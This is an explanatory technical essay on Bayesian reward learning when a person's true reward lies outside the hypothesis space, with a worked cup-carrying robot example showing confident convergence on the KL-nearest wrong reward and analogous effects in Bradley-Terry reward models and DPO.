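# Confident convergence on a wrong reward when the true reward is unrepresentable

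## How an assistant infers what a person wants, and what it cannot infer

In reward learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. It treats choices, demonstrations or corrections as evidence about the person's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person values them. Many such systems are Bayesian, which means they give each candidate reward function in a set, called the hypothesis space, a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. Statisticians call the model misspecified if the hypothesis space leaves out the person's true reward function. In that case, no amount of evidence can add the true function, and more evidence usually makes the machine more confident in whichever wrong candidate best predicts the person's behaviour.

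### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the version that much later work builds on. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes once both have acted, and a discount factor for later rewards. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward R(s, a, a′; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and a prior distribution over the starting state and θ. Play begins with a draw from that prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it.

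On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described this game as the simplest case of a wider class and contrasted it with inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from behaviour. It assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Applied naively, it also produces a robot that watches someone's morning routine and then tries to drink coffee itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game makes the coffee while the person washes their face.

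Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot needs to keep only that belief from the history of the interaction. This simplifies computation, but whatever the robot learns about the person's wishes has to fit into a probability distribution over Θ, the set of possible θ values that a designer chose. In the paper's example, a robot helps to make office supplies, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. No value of θ can represent the wishes of someone who wants paperclips only until the drawer is full.

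Recent work has made these games much larger. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for an online version. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with over 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had around ten or fewer reward parameters. Even a set this large can still leave out what a person wants. Every goal is an arrangement of ten block types in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and the reward counts only progress towards that arrangement, so the set doesn't include the reward of a player who also wants to put the roof on without help.

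The formal game draws the true reward parameter θ from the robot's own prior, so the true reward is always one the robot considers possible. A real person's wishes don't come from a designer's prior, so that prior may not include them.

### From choices to beliefs

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how choices depend on reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off all fit one pattern: the person picks an option c from a set C, roughly according to reward. The usual formula is the Boltzmann-rational one,

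P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward: at β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use the letter for the inverse quantity. Below, high β always means a more reliable person.) With two options the formula reduces to

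P(first option | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ)),

where Δ is the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second.

The model is common in psychology, economics and AI, though nobody thinks people literally choose this way. Jeon and colleagues derive it by considering all the ways a person could choose while coming within a fixed margin of the best reward on average. Of these, the model is the one that assumes least (the maximum-entropy distribution). A wider margin means a lower β.

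Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a new belief:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′).

Here P(r) is the prior, P(r | c) is the posterior (the robot's probability for r after seeing the choice), and the sum runs over the hypothesis space. For a series of choices that are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies the prior by one factor P(c | r) per choice and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The exact calculation is often intractable and working systems approximate it, but the method is still standard in 2026.

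### Why a prior of zero stays at zero

If P(r) = 0 for some reward r, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero after every choice the person makes, however well r predicts those choices. If r gave each of a million choices a probability of 0.99 and its rivals gave each 0.01, the evidence would favour r by a factor of 99 to the millionth power, but r's posterior probability would still be zero.

A reward outside the hypothesis space is in the same position. Adding it to the list with prior zero changes none of the sums in Bayes' rule, so every posterior stays the same and the robot behaves exactly as before. Leaving a reward out is therefore mathematically the same as being certain that it is false. If a designer never thought about the distance between the cup and the person, the robot assigns probability zero to every reward that depends on it.

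In a continuous space every single reward has probability zero, so the relevant fact is that a region of rewards with no prior probability never gains any. Bayes' rule breaks down if every hypothesis gives the observed choice probability zero, since the denominator is then zero. That breakdown would be useful because, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) note in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a choice the robot's model had ruled out would immediately expose the model as faulty, and the robot should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. But with any finite β the Boltzmann formula gives every option in the set a positive probability. Each choice is therefore at worst surprising, and the update still divides all the probability among the available hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning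 from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods consider which hypothesis is correct but never whether any of them is.

As a standard precaution, statisticians keep a little probability on anything short of a logical contradiction. The guarantees for Bayesian reward learning depend on this precaution. Milli and colleagues show that their robot ends up acting on the person's true preferences, provided the prior puts non-zero weight on the true θ. A designer can take the precaution only for rewards they can write down.

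### Ways for a reward to be missing

The clearest case is a missing feature. Most robots score a path by a weighted sum of measured features, such as speed or height above the table, and learn the weights. In an experiment from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), people pushed on a robot arm while it carried a cup. A person who wants the cup farther from their body pushes the arm away. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it detects only that the push also changed the cup's distance from the table, and it learns to carry the cup closer to the table.

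A robot can also have the right features but combine them in the wrong functional form. Someone may mind speed only when the cup is near a laptop. That preference depends on the product of speed and nearness to the laptop, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes such a test, where the true reward contains products of different state variables but the model can use only squares of single variables. A related test in the same paper shows that a wrong reward model can do little harm. Fixing three barely exercised weights at 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, made the result only slightly worse.

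In the most extreme case, no reward function of any form can reproduce the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Under any numerical reward, the differences in reward from the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the first must sum to zero, but the preferences in the example imply differences that do not. Pooling several people's answers can produce preferences like these even when each person is consistent.

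In the remaining case, the set of candidates is too coarse. In their 2020 work, Bobu and colleagues replaced a continuous range of weights with a finite grid so that they could compute the posterior. A person's weights are strictly outside the space if they fall between grid points. This is usually the mildest fault, because a finer grid can bring some candidate arbitrarily close to the truth. But refining a grid over speed, table and laptop weights cannot add a missing feature such as distance from a person's body.

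Adding more features helps up to a point. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with extra, irrelevant features still converged on the right behaviour, while a robot with missing features could do worse than one that only followed orders. But richer feature spaces need more data and computation, and Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human action. That seems right for tasks as open-ended as helping around a house.

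### Two neighbouring problems

A robot can have the true reward in its hypothesis space and still infer the wrong one because it misunderstands how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think some error of this kind is unavoidable, because avoiding it would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the other packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case that Freedman and colleagues simulated, the robot's beliefs moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward, although its prior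 contained the true one.

Missing features change the actions of a robot that uses the single set of weights under which the person's orders are most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong value of β does not change this robot's actions, because it only rescales the weights.

The other related problem is ambiguity, where the true reward is on the list but other rewards on it predict the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much of this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. A complete record of Boltzmann-rational behaviour cannot rule out certain changes to the reward, such as adding reward when the agent enters a state and subtracting it when the agent leaves. This is often harmless, because the same actions are best under all the remaining candidates,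 but it can matter a great deal if the robot moves to an environment that works differently.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where an ambiguous move leads a robot to build the wrong shape. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes, and the person wants the first. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, seeing that move can raise the probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes the person to be. If b is below one third, the probability stays below one half and the robot finishes the second shape. The true goal still has nonzero probability, however, so a more informative signal could raise it further. The paper's remedy is to have the robot read each move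 as a deliberate message.

A robot can learn more about what a person wants by asking better questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot carrying a mug of coffee whose user, while demonstrating the task, paid little attention to how close the mug came to a person. The robot detects the neglected feature, discards its estimate of how much that feature matters to the user, and asks about it directly. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method assumes that distance to the person is already on the robot's list of candidate features.

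### The cup example

The running example simplifies the cup experiment of Bobu and colleagues. A robot repeatedly carries a cup past a person, and each time the person picks one of two possible paths. The person cares only about the distance between the cup and their body, which has weight 2 in their reward. The far path scores 1 more on distance than the near path, so its reward is higher by 2. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and therefore picks the far path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

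The robot has no feature for distance from the body. It can represent two rewards. Under the low-path hypothesis the person likes low paths, and under the fast-path hypothesis the person likes fast ones. Each hypothesis has weight 2 and prior probability 1/2. In every choice, the two paths differ by 1 in both lowness and speed. The robot knows that β = 1 and sees both paths in full.

In 60% of the choices (situation A), the far path is low and slow and the near path is high and fast. In the other 40% (situation B), these properties are swapped. A hypothesis assigns the far path a probability of 0.881 if that path has the property the hypothesis rewards, and 0.119 if it does not.

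| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 60% | 40% |
| Far path | low, slow | high, fast |
| Person picks the far path | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Low-path hypothesis predicts | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Fast-path hypothesis predicts | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The robot fails only because its hypotheses about the reward are missing a feature. Its model of how people choose is correct, and its two hypotheses disagree in every situation, so it can use the person's choices to tell them apart. Even if the robot could give lowness and speed any weights, it could not match the person's choice probabilities. The far path's advantage would be the lowness weight minus the speed weight in situation A, and the negative of that in situation B. The two predicted probabilities of choosing the far path would therefore always add up to 1, whereas the person's add up to 1.762.

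## Why the belief settles on the nearest available hypothesis

After 200 of the person's choices, the cup robot has nearly always put more than 99% of its probability on one of its two hypotheses, even though neither can reproduce those choices. This happens because Bayesian updating shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis predicts the data better, however badly both predict them.

### How the evidence adds up

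The process is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's, measured in nats. The hypotheses are equally probable at 0 nats, the odds are 99 to 1 for the first at about 4.6 nats, and they are 99 to 1 for the second at about −4.6 nats.

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the products of the factors P(c | r) into a sum:

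log-odds after n choices = prior log-odds + Σ ln [P(cᵢ | r₁) / P(cᵢ | r₂)].

The sum runs over the n choices. Each term is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the choice is more probable under r₁ than under r₂.

Let r₁ be the low-path hypothesis and r₂ the fast-path hypothesis. The low path is always the slow one. Each time the person takes it, the log-odds of r₁ over r₂ rise by ln(0.881/0.119) = 2 nats, and each time the person takes the high path, they fall by 2. The robot's belief therefore depends only on how many more times the person has taken the low path than the high one.

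The person takes the low path 88.1% of the time in situation A, where it is the far path, and 11.9% of the time in situation B, where it is the near one. Overall, the person takes the low path in 57.6% of choices. The log-odds gain 2 nats in those choices and lose 2 in the other 42.4%, an average gain of 0.305 nats per choice. The person doesn't care about height, and the log-odds rise on average only because situation A is more common than situation B.

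### What sets the direction and the speed

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value, so after n choices the log-odds are close to n times the expected log-likelihood ratio. This expectation is over the person's actual behaviour, which neither hypothesis describes.

The misfit of a hypothesis has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-probability that the hypothesis loses, per observation, compared with the true distribution p*:

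KL(r) = E[ln (p*(c) / P(c | r))].

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives exactly the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Adding and subtracting the average of ln p*(c) in the expected log-likelihood ratio gives

E[ln (P(c | r₁) / P(c | r₂))] = KL(r₂) − KL(r₁).

This difference is the drift of the log-odds. If r₁ has the smaller divergence, the drift is positive, so the log-odds grow roughly in proportion to n and the odds grow like exp(n × drift). The prior only adds a constant to the log-odds. If the designer had started the robot at 1,000 to 1 against the low-path hypothesis, about 23 choices would have cancelled that on average.

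In situation A, the low-path hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities and loses nothing. In situation B, it reverses them and loses 1.523 nats per choice on average. Since B makes up 40% of the choices, the divergence of the low-path hypothesis is 0.4 × 1.523 = 0.609 nats per choice. The fast-path hypothesis is right in B and wrong in A, so its divergence is 0.6 × 1.523 = 0.914. The difference is 0.305, the same drift the count gave.

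Individual runs vary widely around this average. The change in log-odds from one choice has a standard deviation of 1.98 nats, more than six times the drift, so chance mostly determines the early log-odds. But the average grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the average overtakes one standard deviation at about 42 choices. After 200 choices, the log-odds average 61, equivalent to odds of more than 10^26 to 1, with a standard deviation of 28.

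| Choices seen | Average log-odds for low-path | Standard deviation | Runs over 99 to 1 for low-path | Runs over 99 to 1 for fast-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 32% | 7% |
| 50 | 15 | 14 | 75% | 7% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 89% | 3% |
| 200 | 61 | 28 | 97% | 1% |

With a longer list of hypotheses, the same calculation applies to each rival. If one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than all the others, the odds against every rival grow exponentially, and the posterior of the nearest hypothesis tends to 1 at a speed that depends on the second-nearest hypothesis. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) give the example of a learner who observes a fair coin but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. The learner becomes certain that the probability is 0.6.

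The belief does not always settle on the candidate numerically closest to the truth, as it did in that example. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the candidates are 0.8 and 0.99. The candidate 0.99 is numerically closer, but its divergence is about four times as large (0.145 against 0.037 nats) because it gives tails a probability of only 1%, so each tails counts heavily against it. In the same way, a choice that a reward hypothesis with very large weights rates as nearly impossible counts heavily against that hypothesis each time the person makes it.

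The robot doesn't have the true distribution, so it can't calculate a hypothesis's divergence from it, but it doesn't need to do so to find the nearest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) notes that the difference in KL divergence between two hypotheses equals the difference in their expected log loss. A hypothesis's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The robot can add up this loss over the choices it sees, and apart from the prior, Bayesian updating ranks hypotheses by that total alone.

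### Normalising removes the absolute fit

The drift depends only on the difference between the two divergences. Divergences of 0 and 0.305 would produce the same average log-odds as the cup robot's 0.609 and 0.914, and so would 5 and 5.305. With divergences of 0 and 0.305, the better hypothesis is exactly true, but the log-odds would climb no faster, on average, than they do for the cup robot, whose hypotheses are both wrong.

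The denominator of Bayes' rule contains the information about absolute fit. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) explains that this denominator is the prior predictive probability of the data, which is the probability the model gave to the data in advance, averaged over its hypotheses. If every hypothesis predicts badly, this number is lower than it would be under a good model, but the posterior probabilities that result from dividing by it do not show how low it was.

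In the cup example, the evidence the robot discards is much stronger than the evidence it uses. Over 200 choices, the true reward would on average have given the person's behaviour a probability about e^122 (roughly 10^53) times as high as the low-path hypothesis gave it. If the designer had included the true reward with a prior of only one in a trillion, it would typically have overtaken the low-path hypothesis within about 45 choices. Because the true reward is not among the robot's hypotheses, the 122 nats of evidence against the low-path hypothesis change nothing, while 61 nats against the fast-path hypothesis make the robot almost certain that the low-path hypothesis is correct.

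### The general results and their conditions

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, an early general treatment, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data, and it can contain more than one point. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) then gave conditions under which the posterior shrinks to a single point even if the model is wrong. Berk found that exponential models behave well under mild assumptions. The Boltzmann formula with weighted features is an exponential model when the set of options is fixed.

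Esponda and Pouzo state a modern version for hypotheses with finitely many parameters. The posterior probability of any closed set of hypotheses that excludes the nearest ones falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap in KL divergence between the nearest hypothesis in the set and the nearest overall. The proof requires a bounded range of parameters, probabilities that change continuously with them, a limit on how far any hypothesis's probabilities can be from the true ones, and a prior density that is positive throughout the range. Boltzmann models with bounded weights and a finite β meet the second and third conditions, since they never give an option probability zero.

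Much richer hypothesis spaces need stronger conditions. In the main result for that case, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, require the prior to put enough probability close to the nearest hypothesis. They also limit the complexity of the space, measured by how many convex sets it takes to cover the more distant hypotheses when a statistical test must be able to rule out each set. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, found simpler proofs that don't use the tests. They also constructed examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate around the nearest hypothesis even though the prior puts probability arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence.

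In a regression example of this failure from Grünwald and van Ommen, half of the data points lie exactly at the origin and the other half scatter around a flat line, but the model assumes equal noise everywhere. The flat line is both the correct curve and the nearest hypothesis, but when polynomials of up to degree 50 are available, the posterior favours complicated curves that predict new points badly. A blend of many complicated curves assigns the data higher probability than any single curve does, so updating favours the blend. In a related experiment with one large but finite model, the posterior eventually reached the right answer, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. In *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) reanalysed one of these regression examples and attributed the problem largely to the prior settings and the number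 of parameters relative to the data. A different prior with weak settings would bring the posterior close to the nearest hypothesis.

This problem doesn't arise with a finite list of hypotheses. If the nearest hypothesis has a nonzero prior and a strictly smaller divergence than its rivals, the summed log-likelihood ratios concentrate the belief on it as data accumulate. For reward models as flexible as a large neural network, it is reasonable to expect convergence on the nearest hypothesis, but the theorems don't establish how much data that takes.

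Other common ways of fitting a model converge on the same hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo point out that this is true of maximum likelihood, which keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that variational inference, a fast approximation to the posterior, also centres on the value with the smallest KL divergence. A robot that uses variational inference to save computation therefore settles on the same hypothesis as one that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

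### When the situation changes from choice to choice

The simplest theorems assume that every observation comes from the same distribution. A person's choices don't, because the options differ from one occasion to the next. If situations are drawn at random with fixed probabilities each time, as in the cup example, the theorems still apply, because the pair of situation and choice has the same distribution every time. The relevant divergence is then an average over situations. If a work schedule or a robot's own plan sets the order of situations instead, the theory needs an extension.

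Ramamoorthi and colleagues sketched a result that Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, developed for responses that depend on observed circumstances. The two assumptions that matter most for reward learning are that every kind of situation keeps recurring, so that its long-run share stays above zero, and that a single hypothesis is the best available one in every situation. Under these assumptions, and some conditions on continuity and boundedness, the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis.

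The cup robot example violates the assumption of a single best hypothesis, since the low-path hypothesis is best in A and the fast-path hypothesis is best in B. Missing features often cause this, because a stand-in feature that tracks the missing one in some situations can move in the opposite direction in others. With only two hypotheses, though, the theorem isn't needed, because we can add up the log-likelihood ratios directly. The log-odds gain 1.523 nats per choice in A and lose 1.523 in B, so the belief converges as long as the shares of A and B approach unequal values.

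If the shares never settle, the belief doesn't settle either. Suppose the person faces choices in blocks that double in length: 100 in A, 200 in B, 400 in A, then 800 in B. At the ends of these blocks, the average log-odds are 152, −152, 457 and −762. The robot is practically certain at the end of every block, then switches to the opposite belief in the next. From the third block on, it ends each block more confident than the last.

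A robot can also influence which situations come up. Esponda and Pouzo extend the convergence result to learners whose actions shape their own data. For these learners, the nearest hypothesis depends on the mix of actions. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. A straight demand line with intercept 42 and slope 4 would fit these averages perfectly, but the monopolist considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. After a long spell at either price, any best-fitting line makes the other price look more profitable. The monopolist therefore never settles on one price, and if the frequencies of the two prices stabilise, it charges the high price one time in 36. If the cup robot's own behaviour pushed the share of situation A below one half, the fast-path hypothesis would become the nearest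 one.

### Ties and near-ties

When the share is exactly one half, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.762 nats, so the log-odds have zero drift and follow a random walk that moves 2 nats up or down with equal probability. Berk found that a posterior may fail to converge in any sense within the asymptotic carrier. Esponda and Pouzo credit him with the standard example, a fair coin with candidate probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. In that example, the posterior for each candidate repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, whatever the prior.

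In a tie, the robot still usually becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, because its log-odds follow a random walk, which spends little of its time near zero. After 100 choices, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 20 nats, and the robot is more than 99 to 1 sure of one hypothesis in about 76% of runs. It falls short of that only if the person's counts of low and high paths are equal or differ by two. The share of runs with this much confidence rises to 92% after 1,000 choices and about 98% after 10,000. Chance alone decides which hypothesis the robot is sure of. Reversals are rare, with the log-odds returning to zero only about 79 times on average in 10,000 choices. Those returns come in clusters, separated by long stretches of near-certainty.

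Doob's martingale convergence theorem implies that a Bayesian's posterior converges with probability one if a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from that hypothesis. A robot that reasoned from its own prior would therefore expect its belief to settle. But as Esponda and Pouzo stress, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence if the data come from a distribution outside the model.

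Exact ties are rare, but a near-tie behaves like one for a long time. If A makes up 51% of the choices, the drift is 0.030 nats per choice, and the average log-odds take about 4,300 choices to reach one standard deviation. Until well after that point, the robot is usually very confident, but largely luck determines which hypothesis it favours.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this pattern in published research. A well-known macroeconomics study had compared nine versions of an economic model and given one of them a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of these, a single version had a posterior probability above 0.99, but five versions reached that level in at least one data set. They also reanalysed a brain-imaging study that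 had put a probability of 1.00 on sound entering a network through one region. In a noticeable fraction of the resampled data sets, the evidence was just as conclusive for another region.

For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues also worked out what makes the log-odds vary so much from sample to sample. The variance is larger when the two models' best approximations to the data are further apart, and larger still if the models understate the noise. It doesn't depend directly on how wrong the models are, although very wrong models can differ more from each other. This suggests that a short list of sharply different reward hypotheses is especially prone to the problem. The cup robot has such a list, with two hypotheses that make opposite predictions in every situation.

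### Continuous weights and misleading precision

Many systems learn weights that can take any value in a range. If the cup robot learns its lowness and speed weights this way, its predictions depend only on w, the lowness weight minus the speed weight. It predicts that the person takes the low path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)) in either situation. The nearest hypothesis matches the overall low-path rate of 57.6%, which gives w = 0.307.

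No single value of w can collect all the probability, but the posterior still narrows. The KL divergence is lowest at w = 0.307. At a small distance d from there, it is higher by about ½Vd², where V is the curvature at the minimum, here 0.244. After n choices, the posterior density at that distance is about exp(−½nVd²) times its peak. The posterior is therefore approximately normal, with standard deviation 1/√(nV), which is 0.143 after 200 choices and 0.014 after 20,000. The minimum divergence doesn't affect this narrowing. It would be zero for a correct model and is 0.316 nats per choice for the cup robot, but normalising removes the difference, as it did with two hypotheses.

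The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the general form of this result for correct models. It also justifies reading the posterior's width as a margin of error, since about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in a wrong model the posterior still approaches a normal distribution and narrows at the usual rate, but around the nearest hypothesis. Its width is then no longer a reliable margin of error, because it reflects only the curvature V, while the estimate's variation across data sets also depends on how much the data actually vary.

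For example, suppose a robot's model assumes a variance of 1 for normally distributed data whose true variance is σ². If σ is above 1, the robot's interval for the mean is too narrow by a factor of σ. With σ = 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 49% of the time, and coverage falls towards zero as σ grows. If σ is below 1, the interval is wider than necessary.

For the cup robot, whether the posterior width is correct depends on how the situations arise. If they are drawn independently at random, the width happens to be correct. But suppose the layout of the room fixes the situation for a whole day, and the robot sees 20 choices a day. On some days the person takes the low path nearly every time, and on other days hardly ever. The robot has no feature that explains the difference, so it treats 20 choices with a shared cause as 20 independent pieces of evidence. After 200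 days the posterior standard deviation is 0.032, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across sets of 200 days is about 0.110, and a 95% interval contains 0.307 only about 43% of the time. A robot with a feature for distance from the body would not have this problem, because the person is equally likely to choose the far path on every day.

Even an interval of the right width would only locate 0.307, the mixture of lowness and speed that best predicts the person's choices. The person gives both features a weight of zero. Tempered updating, which makes each observation count for less, can widen the interval, but with enough data the interval still narrows around 0.307.

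## Nearest in predicted behaviour, not in what the person values

KL divergence determines where the robot's belief settles, but it measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the person's choices in the situations the robot has watched. Even if a hypothesis has zero divergence, the person can lose a large amount of reward when the robot acts on it.

### What the cup robot costs the person

Once the cup robot is almost certain of the low-path hypothesis, it takes the low path every time. In situation A this is the far path, which the person prefers. In situation B it is the near path, and the person loses 2. B makes up 40% of training tasks, so the average loss at that mix is 0.8 per task compared with always taking the far path.

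A robot that always took the path the person picked would lose only 0.24 per task, because the person picks the near path 11.9% of the time. The cup robot does worse than that robot even on the mix it learned from. If the share of B rises to 90%, perhaps because someone moves the furniture, the cup robot's loss rises to 1.8 per task, while a robot that tossed a coin would lose 1.

Once the robot takes over the carrying, it no longer sees the person choose, so its belief doesn't change. If the person kept choosing paths and the robot kept learning, the new mix would eventually reverse that belief. With B at 90%, the log-odds fall by 1.22 nats per choice on average, so about 50 choices would cancel the 61 nats from the first 200. The robot would then become sure of the fast-path hypothesis, which is wrong only in A, and the loss would drop to 0.2 per task.

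The mix of training data also determines which hypothesis the robot becomes sure of. If B had made up 60% of the data, the robot would have become sure of the fast-path hypothesis, even though the person wanted the same things.

| Share of B in training | Hypothesis that wins | Its divergence (nats per choice) | Loss per task if B is 10% of tasks | If B is 40% | If B is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
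| 0% | low-path | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | low-path | 0.609 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% | fast-path | 0.609 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | fast-path | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If the robot had seen only A, the low-path hypothesis would have fitted perfectly, because in A the low path is always the far one. The two features are confounded in A, meaning that they vary together, so their effects cannot be separated there. The robot would have reached odds of 99 to 1 after about three choices on average. Comparing its predictions with those choices would not have revealed a fault, but the robot would still lose 2 in every B task.

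Confounding also affects a robot that can represent the true reward. If it has a distance feature but sees only A, the low-path hypothesis and the true one predict the same choices, so their relative odds don't change from the prior. But that robot is at least uncertain, and in its first B task its two remaining hypotheses rank different paths highest. The cup robot has only one hypothesis left, so it finds no such disagreement.

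Learning continuous weights doesn't help. At the training mix, the fitted lowness weight minus the fitted speed weight is 0.307, so the robot believes the choice of path matters less than it did under the low-path hypothesis. But because the difference is positive, the robot still takes the low path every time and the person loses just as much. If B made up 60% of the data, the difference would be −0.307 and the robot would always take the fast path.

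### Why the two measures come apart

Both measures are averages over situations, but they average different quantities with different weights:

divergence = Σ p(s) · KL(s)

loss = Σ q(s) · L(s)

Here p(s) is the share of situation s in the training data, and q(s) is its share in the tasks the robot performs. KL(s) is the hypothesis's divergence in that situation, and L(s) is the reward the person loses if the robot takes the option the hypothesis rates highest. A situation absent from training adds nothing to the total divergence, however often the robot encounters it later.

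Even if the two mixes are the same, KL(s) and L(s) can differ greatly. Suppose one of two options is better by D and a hypothesis rates it worse by D. Acting on the hypothesis loses D. The divergence is

KL(s) = βD · tanh(βD/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1. In the cup example, β is 1 and D is 2, which gives 1.523. If the person were much less reliable, with β = 0.1, the divergence would be only 0.020 nats, about 76 times smaller, yet the robot would still lose 2. An unreliable person's choices depend only weakly on the reward, so a hypothesis can get the reward backwards and still predict almost as well as the truth.

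Rare situations with high stakes cause similar trouble. Suppose one hypothesis reverses a preference worth 20 that comes up in one of every thousand choices, while another reverses a preference worth 1 that comes up in one of every ten. With β = 1, their divergences are about 0.020 and 0.046 nats per choice, so the belief converges on the first. The first is also better for the person on the training mix, since it loses 0.02 per choice and the second loses 0.1. But if the rare situation later makes up a tenth of the robot's tasks, the first hypothesis loses 2 per task, while the second still loses about 0.1.

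### Learned rewards in language models

The same dependence on the data appears in a common method for training language models, which fits a reward to people's comparisons of two responses using the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann formula for two options. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that this method minimises a constant plus a multiple of an average KL divergence over pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If no reward in the model's range reproduces people's preferences, training converges on the nearest reward by this weighted measure, and pairs that nobody compared don't affect which reward that is.

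Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Each setting of the language model's parameters implies a reward for every response. There are far fewer parameters than possible prompts and responses, so most reward functions can't be represented this way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the true reward is one of these, DPO also settles on the KL-nearest reward it can represent, with each kind of comparison weighted by how many the data contains.

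In the example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter. To a close approximation, that parameter can only raise the implied reward of the first response and lower that of the second by the same amount, or do the reverse. The third response's implied reward stays at zero. When nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises the first because people usually prefer it, which lowers the second, the best of the three. The trained model favours the first response over the second, and its average true reward is lower than before training. This happens even with unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the method assumes. If most comparisons had involved the second response, the same model would have learned to favour it. The analysis covers training that keeps the model close to its starting point.

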